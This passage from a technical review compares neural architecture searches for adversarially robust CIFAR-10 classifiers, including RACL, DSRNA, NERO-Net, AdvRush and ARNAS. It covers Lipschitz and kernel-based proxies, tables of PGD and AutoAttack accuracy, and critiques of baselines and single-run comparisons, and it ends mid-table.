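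Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, estimate this constant from the operations in a cell. Their method, RACL, starts with a constant $\lambda_o$ for each operation $o$:

- 0 for an edge that carries nothing;
- 1 for a skip connection or max pooling;
- $1/\sqrt{S}$ for average pooling that moves $S$ pixels at a time;
- the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a convolution, which is the most that the convolution can stretch any input.

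A mixture of operations has a constant no larger than the weighted sum of their constants. When one part of a network feeds the next, the constants multiply. Dong and colleagues therefore bound the constant of the whole network by

$$\lambda_F \le C\prod_{k}\prod_{j}\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\lambda_o .$$

Here $k$ indexes the cells and $j$ the nodes in a cell, $\alpha$ weights the operations on an edge, $\beta$ weights the edges that enter a node, and $C$ covers the parts of the network that the search can't change. The product grows quickly. If each of eight cells had a constant of 2, the bound would be 256 times $C$, although a real attack might never stretch the image by that much.

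RACL does not treat $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed numbers. It draws them from log-normal distributions, which produce only positive values, and adjusts the distributions during the search. The logarithm of the bound then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Dong and colleagues require the bound to stay below a target $\lambda^*$ with probability at least $\eta$, which means

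$$\frac{\ln\lambda^* - \mu}{\sigma} \ge \Phi^{-1}(\eta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\eta$ = 0.9, the mean must lie at least 1.28 standard deviations below the target. In practice they replace $\sigma$ with $\sigma^2$ to make the constraint easier to optimise.

The constraint favours operations without weights, because pooling, skip connections and empty edges have constants of at most 1, while a convolution's constant can be larger. A search based only on the bound would fill the cell with operations without weights, and such cells were the weakest after adversarial training. RACL avoids this because it also minimises the clean loss. Its final network has 3.6 million weights, about as many as other networks from this search space.

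The Lipschitz constraint did little for undefended networks. After standard training, RACL's architecture had 1.93% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 0.18% for PC-DARTS, the clean-accuracy search that RACL builds on. Under FGSM it reached 50.53%, well below the 61.53% of the hand-designed DenseNet-121. A network that fails on 98% of images under attack has almost no robustness, so the advantage over PC-DARTS does not support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that an architecture can provide robustness by itself. If the constraint is useful, it must be because architectures that satisfy it respond better to adversarial training.

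Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, propose two other bounds for a DARTS-style search. The first uses the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel value. If $J_k$ is the row for output $f_k$, a first-order expansion gives

$$|f_k(x+\delta) - f_k(x)| \approx |J_k\,\delta| \le \varepsilon\,\|J_k\|_1 \quad \text{when } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

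The norm $\|J_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute derivatives in that row. An attacker can reach the bound with a single FGSM-like step that targets $f_k$ instead of the loss. The search minimises the clean loss together with the average of these norms over the outputs and the validation images. AdvRush limits how fast the gradient changes, whereas this search limits the gradient's size. The bound applies only very close to the image, and a network can have small derivatives there but large ones a few colour levels away.

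The second bound holds for every perturbation up to a stated size. For each operation, Hosseini and colleagues compute two linear functions that enclose its output from above and below. They scale these functions by the architecture parameters and combine them from the first layer to the last. This gives a certified perturbation size, below which no attack can change the network's decision. The search maximises this size.

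A certificate is the strongest kind of evidence about a trained network, but here it covers only very small perturbations. For the architecture that DSRNA found by maximising the certificate, the average certified perturbation size on CIFAR-10 was 0.0049, or about 1.2 colour levels. This is twice the size for RobNet-large but less than a sixth of the usual limit of eight levels. The certificate gives no guarantee between that size and the usual limit, where the attacks in this literature operate.

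The accuracies that Hosseini and colleagues report under attack are hard to interpret. They list clean accuracy of about 97% and accuracy of about 60% under PGD. They describe the final training as 600 epochs from scratch and don't mention attacks during it, yet the best undefended network in the study by Devaguptapu and colleagues kept only 26.2% accuracy under PGD. Either the 97% and 60% come from differently trained networks or the attack was unusually ineffective, so we can't use them to judge how well the bounds predict robustness after adversarial training.

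REASON, a supernet search that Gambella and colleagues describe, takes a similar approach. It scores candidates with CLEVER, a robustness measure that does not depend on any particular attack.

### Adversarial examples made in advance

Another way to save computation is to prepare the attacks once and reuse them for every candidate. In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues made 9,791 adversarial images by attacking four hand-designed networks (DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet and VGG-16). Some attacks could change a few pixels by any amount, and others could change any number of pixels by a small amount. They then adapted NSGA-Net, an evolutionary search without a robustness objective, to look for architectures with low error on clean images, low error on these adversarial images, and few operations per image.

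The attack never uses a candidate's own gradients, so quirks in those gradients cannot give the candidate an advantage on this measure. However, the measure tests only whether a candidate shares the weaknesses of four other networks. About two-thirds of the images came from attacks on LeNet and VGG-16, the two easiest networks to fool. Valentim and colleagues argue that such a substitute is inadequate compared with attacking each candidate directly.

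Adversarial images made for one network can still be used to rank other networks well after adversarial training. Mok and colleagues tested six adversarially trained networks on images made to attack a seventh, ResNet-18. Accuracies were about 15 points higher than under a direct PGD attack, but the networks ranked in the same order, except for three whose accuracies under the direct attack were within 0.2 points of each other. RoCo-NAS scores candidates that have had no adversarial training, so this result does not show that those scores predict robustness after adversarial training.

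### Scores from untrained networks

A search can avoid training altogether if a network's random starting weights reveal how well it will learn. The theory behind several of these scores uses the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output $f$ and weights $W$, the kernel compares two images by the gradients of their outputs with respect to the weights:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial W} \right\rangle .$$

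If the kernel is large for a pair of images, a training step on one of them also changes the output for the other. In an extremely wide network, the weights hardly move from their starting values and the kernel stays almost constant. The kernel matrix $K$, which holds the values for all pairs of training images, then describes how training proceeds from start to finish. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the outputs $f$ change at the rate $-K(f-y)$, where $y$ holds the correct labels. The error along an eigenvector of $K$ shrinks faster the larger its eigenvalue is.

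The same matrix gives a bound on test error. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that does not depend on the kernel, it is

$$\text{expected error} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{D^2\; y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{N}},$$

where $D$ is the number of layers and $N$ is the number of training examples. Take two images with made-up kernel values of 1 for each image with itself and 0.9 for the pair. The eigenvalues of $K$ are 1.9 and 0.1. If both images belong to the same class, so that $y = (1, 1)$, then $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ is about 1.05. If they belong to opposite classes, so that $y = (1, -1)$, it is 20. The task is hard when the network treats images from different classes as similar. An attack that raised the pair's value to 0.95 would double the second figure to 40.

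Wu and colleagues extended this theory to adversarial training. In their setting, a share $\beta$ of the training loss comes from attacked images and the rest from clean ones. The kernel that bounds clean error is

$$K_{\mathrm{all}} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar{K}_\rho + \bar{K}_\rho^{\top}\big) + \beta^2\hat{K}_\rho .$$

The matrix $K$ compares clean images with each other, $\hat{K}_\rho$ compares attacked images with each other, and $\bar{K}_\rho$ compares clean images with attacked ones. The kernel that bounds robust error has the same form, but every image in it has undergone one more attack. Images attacked once replace the clean ones, and images attacked twice replace those attacked once. The second attack starts from the result of the first, so it can end up outside the original limit. At the two extremes of $\beta$, only one kernel remains in each bound:

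| Training | Kernel that bounds clean error | Kernel that bounds robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only ($\beta$ = 0) | Clean images | Images attacked once |
| Attacked images only ($\beta$ = 1) | Images attacked once | Images attacked twice |

If a network trains only on attacked images, as in standard adversarial training, the kernel for clean images appears in neither bound. This is a theoretical reason to compute a training-free score on attacked images, even when the user cares only about clean accuracy after adversarial training.

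Wu and colleagues then tested such scores on NAS-RobBench-201. Kernels built on attacked images had clearly higher rank correlations with accuracy after adversarial training than kernels built on clean images. The correlation also increased with the size of the attack used to measure accuracy. Kernels built with FGSM generally did better than those built with PGD, even though FGSM takes less compute.

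The experiments support the theory only loosely. The bounds apply to very wide networks with two classes, and the theory covers choices of activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes rather than the five operations of NAS-Bench-201. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis in which the weights barely move can't fully explain how practical networks learn. A simpler form of the bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, but their score estimates it with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example with two images, raising the pair's value from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the smallest eigenvalue but slightly increases the Frobenius norm, so although the score may work well in practice, the bound doesn't explain why.

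A better correlation across the whole space also did little to improve the final choice. KNAS, whose kernel used attacked images, barely beat NASWOT, which did not use them.

Two more recent scores are designed to measure robustness directly. Feng and colleagues derive an upper bound on the adversarial loss from a network's initial weights, without training it. Yang and colleagues use a training-free measure, the R-Score, to search a space of about $10^{20}$ networks. They report that their search, TRNAS, beat other robust architecture searches whether or not the attacker had full access to the network.

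TRNAS may succeed partly because of the kinds of cells it selects. Yang and colleagues found that the R-Score tends to favour convolutions over pooling, separable convolutions over dilated ones, and small filters over large ones. The failed DARTS searches with an adversarial loss showed the opposite of the first two preferences. A score with these preferences will avoid bad cells, but clean-searched cells such as P-DARTS already contain many separable convolutions. To show that the R-Score measures something specific to robustness, researchers would have to compare it with a simple count of separable convolutions or weights among the best candidates.

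### NERO-Net, a search that hardened badly

NERO-Net shows that a stand-in can improve during a search while the robustness it should predict gets worse. Valentim and colleagues wanted an architecture that resists attacks without adversarial training. They started each of five evolutionary runs with the NSGA-Net architecture and mutated copies of it, so the winner descends from the network they later compare it with. Earlier researchers had found NSGA-Net by searching on clean accuracy.

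In each of 100 generations, the search produces four new candidates by adding, copying or removing layers, changing connections, or altering settings such as the number of filters. It also evolves the optimiser and learning rate that each candidate uses. A candidate trains on 43,000 clean images for between 10 and 30 minutes. The search then measures its clean accuracy $C$ on 3,500 other images and its accuracy $A$ under FGSM at 8/255, where $A$ counts only images that the candidate classified correctly before the attack. The two combine into a fitness score:

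$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4 .$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which clean accuracy has 16 times the weight of FGSM accuracy. The harmonic mean is most sensitive to its lower term, so FGSM accuracy still matters. For the winning architecture, one point of clean accuracy raised the score about as much as 2.3 points of FGSM accuracy.

Valentim and colleagues added two safeguards. The search uses clean accuracy alone until the population's average reaches 80%, which took as long as 29 generations in one run. It also penalises any candidate that assigns more than 90% of images to one class. Such a network classifies few images correctly, but an attack rarely changes its predictions, so without this rule its value of $A$ could be misleadingly high.

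The best of the roughly 2,000 candidates had 87.49% clean accuracy and 33.25% accuracy under FGSM. Valentim and colleagues then trained this architecture and NSGA-Net from scratch ten times each, on clean images for 350 epochs and, in separate runs, with seven-step PGD for 200 epochs. The table gives the averages. Accuracies under attack use the same count as $A$. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks have the usual limit of 8/255. The $\ell_2$ attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.5, and AutoAttack includes only its two PGD variants for these.

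| Test | NSGA-Net, standard | NERO-Net, standard | NSGA-Net, hardened | NERO-Net, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| FGSM, $\ell_\infty$ | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| 20-step PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | | | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| One-step attack, $\ell_2$ | 54.99% | 58.35% | 76.25% | 77.88% |
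| 20-step PGD, $\ell_2$ | 0.28% | 8.69% | 64.45% | 72.83% |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ | | | 60.79% | 70.98% |

After standard training, NERO-Net is 8.2 points more accurate than NSGA-Net under FGSM, the attack used in the search. After hardening, it is 4.8 points less accurate under FGSM and 6.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Over the whole test set, AutoAttack leaves NERO-Net with 33.96% accuracy and NSGA-Net with about 40%. These two figures are comparable with the 46.79% of hardened DARTS, which is also measured over the whole test set. Evolving a clean-searched architecture for FGSM accuracy thus made it harden less well against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

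The PGD row shows that, after standard training, PGD found an adversarial example within the same limit for almost every image that NERO-Net had classified correctly under FGSM. FGSM's single long step had missed these examples. A search can raise FGSM accuracy by making the loss flatter, which is the aim of AdvRush, or by making it so uneven that one long step misses adversarial examples. The second kind of gain disappears when the attacker takes shorter steps, and there is no reason to expect it to help adversarial training.

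On NAS-Bench-201, by contrast, undefended FGSM accuracy predicted hardened PGD accuracy well, but those architectures hadn't been chosen for their FGSM accuracy. A search that maximises a score tends to find candidates whose score is misleadingly high, especially in a space as large and varied as NERO-Net's, and a correlation measured over a whole space can't rule this out.

NERO-Net does much better under $\ell_2$ attacks. After hardening, it leads by 10.2 points under AutoAttack, or by about 8 points over the whole test set, although neither the search nor the adversarial training used $\ell_2$ attacks. Valentim and colleagues argue that this partly makes up for the weaker $\ell_\infty$ results, and it does for a user who expects $\ell_2$ attacks. The lead may also arise because NERO-Net does better against smaller changes, since an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over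 a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 2.3 colour levels. Testing both hardened networks with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of two or three colour levels would help to show whether the lead comes from the type of attack or its size.

Valentim and colleagues attribute the poor $\ell_\infty$ result to the network's size and its training. NERO-Net has 26.7 million weights, compared with 3.4 million for NSGA-Net. They suggest that a network eight times larger needs more data and training time, and that the shared training recipe may suit smaller networks better. In preliminary experiments, changing the training settings for their architecture measurably changed its accuracy under attack, though only with standard training. Pang and colleagues also found adversarial training very sensitive to its settings, so a better recipe would probably recover some of the loss.

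Size alone does not convincingly explain NERO-Net's lower accuracy under attack. The wide residual network that Li and colleagues hardened has 46.2 million weights, and it reached 45.84% under twenty-step PGD after similar seven-step training. NERO-Net reached about 37.6% when all test images are counted, as they are in Li and colleagues' figure. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks gained more from adversarial training. NERO-Net's clean accuracy after hardening is within a point of NSGA-Net's, which would be surprising if its training had stopped far too early. NERO-Net also has an unusual four fully connected layers before the output layer, which may respond badly to adversarial training whatever the network's total size.

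Even if the recipe caused the problem, the search could not have avoided it. The search trained each candidate on clean images, with settings that evolved alongside the architecture, so the fitness score did not measure how the architecture would perform under a fixed adversarial training recipe. Valentim and colleagues could test the stand-in more directly by adversarially training the best architecture from every tenth generation of the winning run. If accuracy under AutoAttack fell steadily as the FGSM score rose, the problem would lie with the score. If it fell only when the network became much larger, their explanation would be more plausible.

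## Results of both routes under the same adversarial training

Few researchers have run a clean search and a robustness search in the same space and then adversarially trained both resulting networks in the same way. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), and the network from their robustness search was 17 percentage points more accurate under PGD attack. Later comparisons show much smaller gaps, and in some of them the network from the clean search does better.

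### The 2017 experiment

Cubuk and colleagues ran three searches for cells with reinforcement learning. In each search, a controller proposed cells. They trained a small network built from each cell for 10 epochs on 25,000 images and used the network's score to update the controller.

| Search | Candidates train on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Clean images | Clean accuracy |
| Experiment 1 | Half clean images, half single-step attacks | FGSM accuracy at 8/255 |
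| Experiment 2 | Half clean images, half seven-step PGD | FGSM accuracy at 8/255 |

They then added filters to each winner and trained the larger network for 100 epochs with each of 12 sets of training settings, keeping the version with the best adversarial accuracy on validation images. They adversarially trained the baseline architecture in the same way, with the same 12 sets, so each architecture could use the settings that suited it. Most later comparisons train every network with the same fixed settings.

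The winner of Experiment 2 reached 93.2% accuracy on clean images and 50.1% under PGD at 8/255. Its 17-point lead under PGD implies that the hardened baseline reached about 33%. The winner had 3.5 million weights and the baseline had 4.9 million, so the winner's advantage did not come from size. The winner of Experiment 1 had only 2.3 million weights, and it also beat the baseline under the single-step attack used in its training. It and the baseline both had 95.1% clean accuracy after hardening, so clean accuracy could not have separated them.

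Cubuk and colleagues also analysed 9,360 candidates from Experiment 1. FGSM accuracy correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of weights. But among candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy varied by 22 points, so they concluded that high clean accuracy is not enough for robustness.

The 22-point gap is between the best and worst candidates in a very large group, so a few outliers can widen it. The standard deviation was only 2.6 points. The candidates also trained on single-step attacks and were tested with one. Networks can overfit to such attacks, so some of the highest scores may be misleading. The clean accuracies come from partly adversarial training, not the standard training that a clean search uses.

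### CIFAR-10 comparisons from 2021 and 2024

The ARNAS paper by Ou and colleagues has the widest set of results under one attack suite. It lists networks adversarially trained with seven-step PGD and attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Search | Weights | Operations per image | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Clean | 3.3 million | 547 million | 85.17% | 46.79% |
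| P-DARTS | Clean | 3.4 million | 551 million | 85.37% | 48.52% |
| DSRNA | Direct | 2.0 million | 336 million | 80.93% | 44.87% |
| RobNet-free | Direct | 5.6 million | 800 million | 85.00% | 48.56% |
| RACL | Direct | 3.6 million | 569 million | 83.97% | 48.59% |
| AdvRush | Direct | 4.2 million | 669 million | 85.59% | 49.28% |
| NADAR | Mixed | 4.4 million, without backbone | 700 million | 86.23% | 50.44% |
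| ARNAS | Direct | 4.5 million | 1,270 million | 85.92% | 52.66% |

P-DARTS, whose search never used an attack, beats DSRNA by 3.7 points. It is almost level with RobNet-free and RACL, which lead it by 0.04 and 0.07 points. AdvRush leads it by 0.8 points, NADAR by 1.9 and ARNAS by 4.1. P-DARTS beats DARTS, the other clean-searched network, by 1.7 points, so switching from DARTS to P-DARTS gains more than switching from P-DARTS to AdvRush.

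DSRNA's ranking against RobNet-free is a good reason to compare architectures under identical training. Hosseini and colleagues report about 60% accuracy under PGD for DSRNA, well above RobNet-free's 52.74%, but their figures seem to mix standard-trained and adversarially trained networks. In Ou and colleagues' table, where both networks are adversarially trained, RobNet-free leads with 52.09% under twenty-step PGD, against 49.11% for DSRNA.

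An earlier table by Mok and colleagues also gives clean accuracy after standard training, which is the score that the two-stage route would use.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard training | AutoAttack, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 97.58% | 50.05% |
| P-DARTS | 97.49% | 48.52% |
| DARTS | 97.46% | 46.79% |
| RACL | 96.76% | 47.64% |
| RobNet-free | 96.40% | 48.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.97% | 47.46% |
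| ResNet-18 | 95.84% | 43.22% |

The rankings of the seven networks by clean and robust accuracy agree only partly, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.64. Still, AdvRush ranks first on both, so a user who chose by clean accuracy would also get the most robust network. This is partly luck, because AdvRush leads P-DARTS on clean accuracy by only nine test images, and choosing P-DARTS would have lost 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was enough to pick AdvRush from these candidates, but it took a direct search for robust architectures to find it.

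### Why the 2017 gap was larger

The 17-point gap comes from a weak baseline. The directly searched network's 50.1% almost matches the 50.0% Mądry and colleagues got with a hand-designed network, probably against the same seven-step PGD attack. The DARTS cell, found by clean-accuracy search, later reached 50.45% against a harder twenty-step attack, with fewer weights than either of the 2017 networks, so a clean search can evidently find a much better network than one that reaches only 33% after adversarial training.

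The training recipe may explain much of this. In the 2017 experiments, half of every batch was clean, so half of the loss depended on ordinary accuracy. The winning architecture kept 93.2% accuracy on clean images after adversarial training, while the networks in the later tables, trained only on attacked images, mostly have about 85%. Under the mixed recipe, a network can lower its loss considerably by classifying clean images well, even if it does poorly on attacked ones. Experiment 2 scored its candidates after training on the same mixture, so it could avoid architectures that did this, unlike the clean search.

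Other work shows that the training recipe can change the gap between two fixed architectures. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a standard wide residual network and their own redesign of it, RobustResNet-A1, with three recipes. The first was ordinary adversarial training. The second, TRADES, combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack. The third, MART, gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong. The figures are accuracies under twenty-step PGD.

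| Training | Standard network | RobustResNet-A1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.44% | 57.62% | 5.2 points |
| TRADES | 55.90% | 58.74% | 2.8 points |
| MART | 57.69% | 59.34% | 1.7 points |

The better training recipes helped the weaker architecture most. A robust architecture can partly make up for a worse recipe, and the advantage of a direct search measured under one recipe may shrink by two-thirds under another. Repeating the adversarial training of the two 2017 winners with only attacked images would show how much of the 17 points is due to the architectures.

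Each 2017 search also contributed only one architecture, its winner. The 17-point gap is more than six times the standard deviation among the accurate candidates in Experiment 1, which suggests that the baseline is an unusually weak example of an accurate architecture. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the standard deviation was measured with FGSM on small networks.

### Size, operations and the arrangement of channels

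In Ou and colleagues' table, the three networks that clearly beat P-DARTS are all larger or do more computation. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, give a rough idea of how much this matters. They widened one residual network without changing its proportions and adversarially trained each version on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of weights from 1.07 to 4.27 million raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 50.90% to 54.07%. A further increase to 17.05 million added 0.9 points, and an increase to 68.12 million added another 0.4. Size therefore matters most in the range where the searched networks lie.

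Widening a network to four times as many weights also increases its operations about fourfold, so the first step adds roughly 1.6 points per doubling of operations. Applying that rate to the searched networks gives an estimate of how far extra computation alone might put them ahead of P-DARTS.

| Network | Operations relative to P-DARTS | Expected lead, 20-step PGD | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
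| DSRNA | 0.61 | −1.1 points | −2.2 points |
| RACL | 1.03 | +0.1 points | +0.8 points |
| AdvRush | 1.21 | +0.4 points | +1.4 points |
| RobNet-free | 1.45 | +0.9 points | +0.8 points |
| ARNAS | 2.31 | +1.9 points | +4.6 points |

The rate comes from a different family of networks and a slightly different recipe, so these figures are rough estimates. They suggest that extra computation accounts for all of RobNet-free's lead, a third of AdvRush's and about two-fifths of ARNAS's.

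ARNAS does so much more computation because of how it arranges its channels. A network of this type has three stages, and the image has 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions in them. If $c_i$ is the number of channels in stage $i$ and $p_i$ the number of positions, then to a good approximation

$$\text{weights} \propto \sum_i c_i^2, \qquad \text{operations} \propto \sum_i c_i^2\, p_i .$$

DARTS uses 36, 72 and 144 channels in its three stages, while ARNAS uses 64, 128 and 128. The formulas predict that ARNAS should have 1.35 times the weights of DARTS and 2.37 times the operations, close to the actual ratios of 1.36 and 2.32. ARNAS has more channels in the first two stages and fewer in the last, so it uses more than twice as many operations as DARTS while nearly matching the other networks in weights. Ou and colleagues also note the large number of operations and infer that it contributes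 to robustness.

ARNAS uses one cell design for two stages and a separate design for the remaining stage. Its ablation separates the effect of this arrangement from the effect of the choice of cells. All figures are accuracies under twenty-step PGD.

| Stages that share a cell | Channel ratio | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 : 2 : 2 | 55.87% |
| Second and third | 1 : 2 : 2 | 52.51% |
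| First and third | 1 : 2 : 2 | 50.74% |
| First and second | 1 : 2 : 3 | 53.03% |
| First and second | 1 : 2 : 4 | 52.36% |
| All three | 1 : 2 : 4 | 51.82% |

With the usual 1 : 2 : 4 channel ratio, using a separate cell for the last stage adds 0.5 points. Changing the ratio to 1 : 2 : 2 then adds 3.5. Most of ARNAS's lead over P-DARTS therefore depends on the channel ratio, which Ou and colleagues chose by hand before the search began. But the ratio is not sufficient by itself, because with the same ratio and a different pair of stages sharing a cell, the result was 50.74%, below P-DARTS. Either the cells and the channels have to suit each other or results vary by several points from one search to the next, and with one result per row we can't tell which.

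The two-stage route also allows channels to be rearranged. Huang, Wang and colleagues did this to a clean-searched DARTS network, after finding that residual networks gain more robustness from adversarial training when their last stage is narrower. The change cut DARTS from 6.58 to 2.53 million weights and raised its accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 54.23% to 55.01% at the best point in training, and from 49.44% to 52.36% at the end. The paper's AutoAttack figures for the rearranged DARTS are identical to those for a rearranged DenseNet, probably because of a copying error, so only the PGD figures are usable. The training recipe also differs from Ou and colleagues', but the rearranged DARTS reached 55.01% without a search for robustness, close to the 55.87% of ARNAS.

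Matching networks by number of weights does not make a comparison fair. Huang, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained 125 versions of one residual network that differed only in the number of blocks per stage. Among versions with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about six points. The standard version, with twice as many weights as the best one, ranked 45th.

### Comparisons at equal computation

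Huang, Lu and colleagues compared networks of about five billion operations each, enlarging AdvRush and RACL to match the others. They adversarially trained each network three times with TRADES, using different random seeds. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Origin | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | Hand-designed | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | Direct search | 47.48% | 23.69% |
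| RACL | Direct search | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush | Direct search | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | Rules from adversarial experiments | 54.42% | 26.75% |

AdvRush beats the ordinary wide residual network by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and ties with it on CIFAR-100. RACL is about level with the wide residual network on both datasets, and RobNet is clearly worse. The AdvRush and RACL searches selected cells for far smaller networks than these, which may have put the two at a disadvantage. The table can't settle the choice between the two routes because none of the five networks came from a clean search, but it does show that using a robustness score in the search doesn't guarantee a network that beats a sensible standard design.

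RobustResNet-A1 is the best evidence here for designing networks around robustness. Huang, Lu and colleagues derived its design rules from more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. It scores 2.8 points higher than the wide residual network and has about half as many weights. They also found that squeeze-and-excitation layers, which rescale each channel according to the content of the image, would mislead a clean search. These layers consistently improve residual networks under standard training, but under adversarial training they reduced robustness until the researchers added an extra skip connection around them. The NAS-Bench-201 cells have no similar component, which may be one reason why choosing by clean accuracy lost only 0.3 points in that space.

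Networks found by searching for robustness directly have similar robust accuracy when they use similar amounts of computation. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) lists nine such networks with 1.5 to 1.7 billion operations each, and their accuracy under twenty-step PGD ranges from 51.9% to 53.4%. A hand-designed ResNet-18 reaches 51.9% with 1.1 billion operations. Three of the nine results come from earlier papers. Liu, Cheng and Jin picked the other six after fully training 16 candidates, which favours networks whose training happened to go well.

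Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, also use fixed budgets, from 5 to 40 billion operations. They train an agent to cut a large network down to a smaller robust one and compare it with other ways of doing this, but not with a clean-accuracy search. The agent's reward is based on accuracy on only 256 images. At around 50% accuracy, the choice of images alone gives this measurement a standard deviation of about three points, which is larger than the spread of the nine networks above.

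### Reused baselines and single runs

Ou and colleagues' figures for DARTS, P-DARTS, RobNet-free, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 match those of Mok and colleagues to the last digit, so these five baselines almost certainly come from the 2021 paper, and the ARNAS result from new training in 2024. Both groups describe the same attack, number of epochs and learning rates, but small differences in code or settings could still favour ARNAS or the baselines.

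The results for AdvRush and RACL do differ between the two papers. AdvRush's accuracy under AutoAttack is 50.05% in its own paper and 49.28% in the later one, and its clean accuracy drops from 87.30% to 85.59%. RACL's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 47.64% to 48.59%, which takes it from 0.9 points behind P-DARTS in the first paper to slightly ahead in the second. A difference of less than a point between two rows of these tables can therefore depend on which paper the figures come from.

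The ResNet-18 baseline has a bigger problem. Mok and colleagues report 45.86% accuracy for it under twenty-step PGD, six points less than Liu, Cheng and Jin. Both papers list 11.2 million weights, but Ou and colleagues list 38 million operations for it and Liu, Cheng and Jin list 1,110 million. Different counting methods explain a factor of about two, since Liu, Cheng and Jin also list about twice as many operations for RobNet-free. This leaves a factor of about 15. The version of ResNet-18 made for large photographs shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height before most of the layers process it, which would cut the operations by about that much and leave the number of weights unchanged. If Mok and colleagues trained that version, its low score reflects a poor fit to 32 × 32 images. The score would then be weak evidence that searched architectures gain more from adversarial training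 than hand-designed ones, and the large change in order between DARTS and ResNet-18 after adversarial training would need to be rechecked.

When training stops can affect robust accuracy as much as the choice of architecture, because robust accuracy often peaks and then falls as a network overfits to the attacked training images. Huang, Wang and colleagues report that clean-searched DARTS reaches 45.16% under AutoAttack at the end of training and 49.98% at its best point. This 4.8-point difference is larger than ARNAS's lead over P-DARTS. The best-point figure is slightly inflated because they chose the point by its accuracy under PGD. Still, a table that mixed end-of-training and best-point figures couldn't be used to rank architectures.

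Random variation between training runs is harder to judge, because most of these papers report one number per network. Ou and colleagues ran their search four times with different seeds, but they used the 40 best architectures to count which operations the search selected most often, and their accuracy table gives no spread. By contrast, Valentim and colleagues adversarially trained NSGA-Net and NERO-Net ten times each, and accuracy under AutoAttack had standard deviations of 0.86 and 0.66 points. If the networks in Ou and colleagues' table vary by a similar 0.8 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps above roughly 2.3 points. Only ARNAS's lead over P-DARTS and DSRNA's deficit against it are that large.

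In Huang, Lu and colleagues' comparison at equal computation, the standard deviations for the standard and searched networks on CIFAR-10 were between 0.04 and 0.29 points, though from only three runs each. With variation that small, AdvRush's lead of 0.8 points over P-DARTS could be real.

By either standard, NERO-Net's deficit of 6.7 points against the clean-searched NSGA-Net is too large to attribute to variation between training runs. This is the only one of these comparisons from 2025 or 2026 that compares a clean-searched network with a directly searched one using repeated training, and its result is the opposite of the one from 2017. But it covers only one architecture from each route, and training the same two architectures ten times doesn't show what another run of either search would have found.

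*LESS* (2026), a study of clean search, includes six DARTS searches, three on each of two datasets, and trains all six resulting architectures with the same seed, so the variation among them comes from the search and not from the final training. The paper states that this is not a fully crossed experiment, in which every searched architecture would be trained with every seed. Choosing between the two routes requires a crossed experiment, with perhaps five clean searches and five direct ones in the same space, and each of the ten resulting architectures adversarially trained three times at equal computation.

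Such an experiment should also include random architectures. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and regularised evolution each gave the best result on three of six tasks within the same search space, and a gradient-based search won none. The paper cites this as evidence that the space contains many strong architectures. It did not test robustness, but the DARTS space could likewise contain many architectures that perform well after adversarial training. If cells drawn at random from that space reached about 49% accuracy under AutoAttack after such training, then the searches that produced P-DARTS and AdvRush would have contributed little to their robustness.

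### ABanditNAS and the effect of weak attacks

ABanditNAS is a direct search that starts with a large set of operations and gradually drops those that seem least likely to make the network robust. These operations include denoising blocks and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. In the figures below, again from Ou and colleagues, its ranking depends on the attack. AutoPGD here means the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

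| Attack, 8/255 | P-DARTS | ABanditNAS | ARNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
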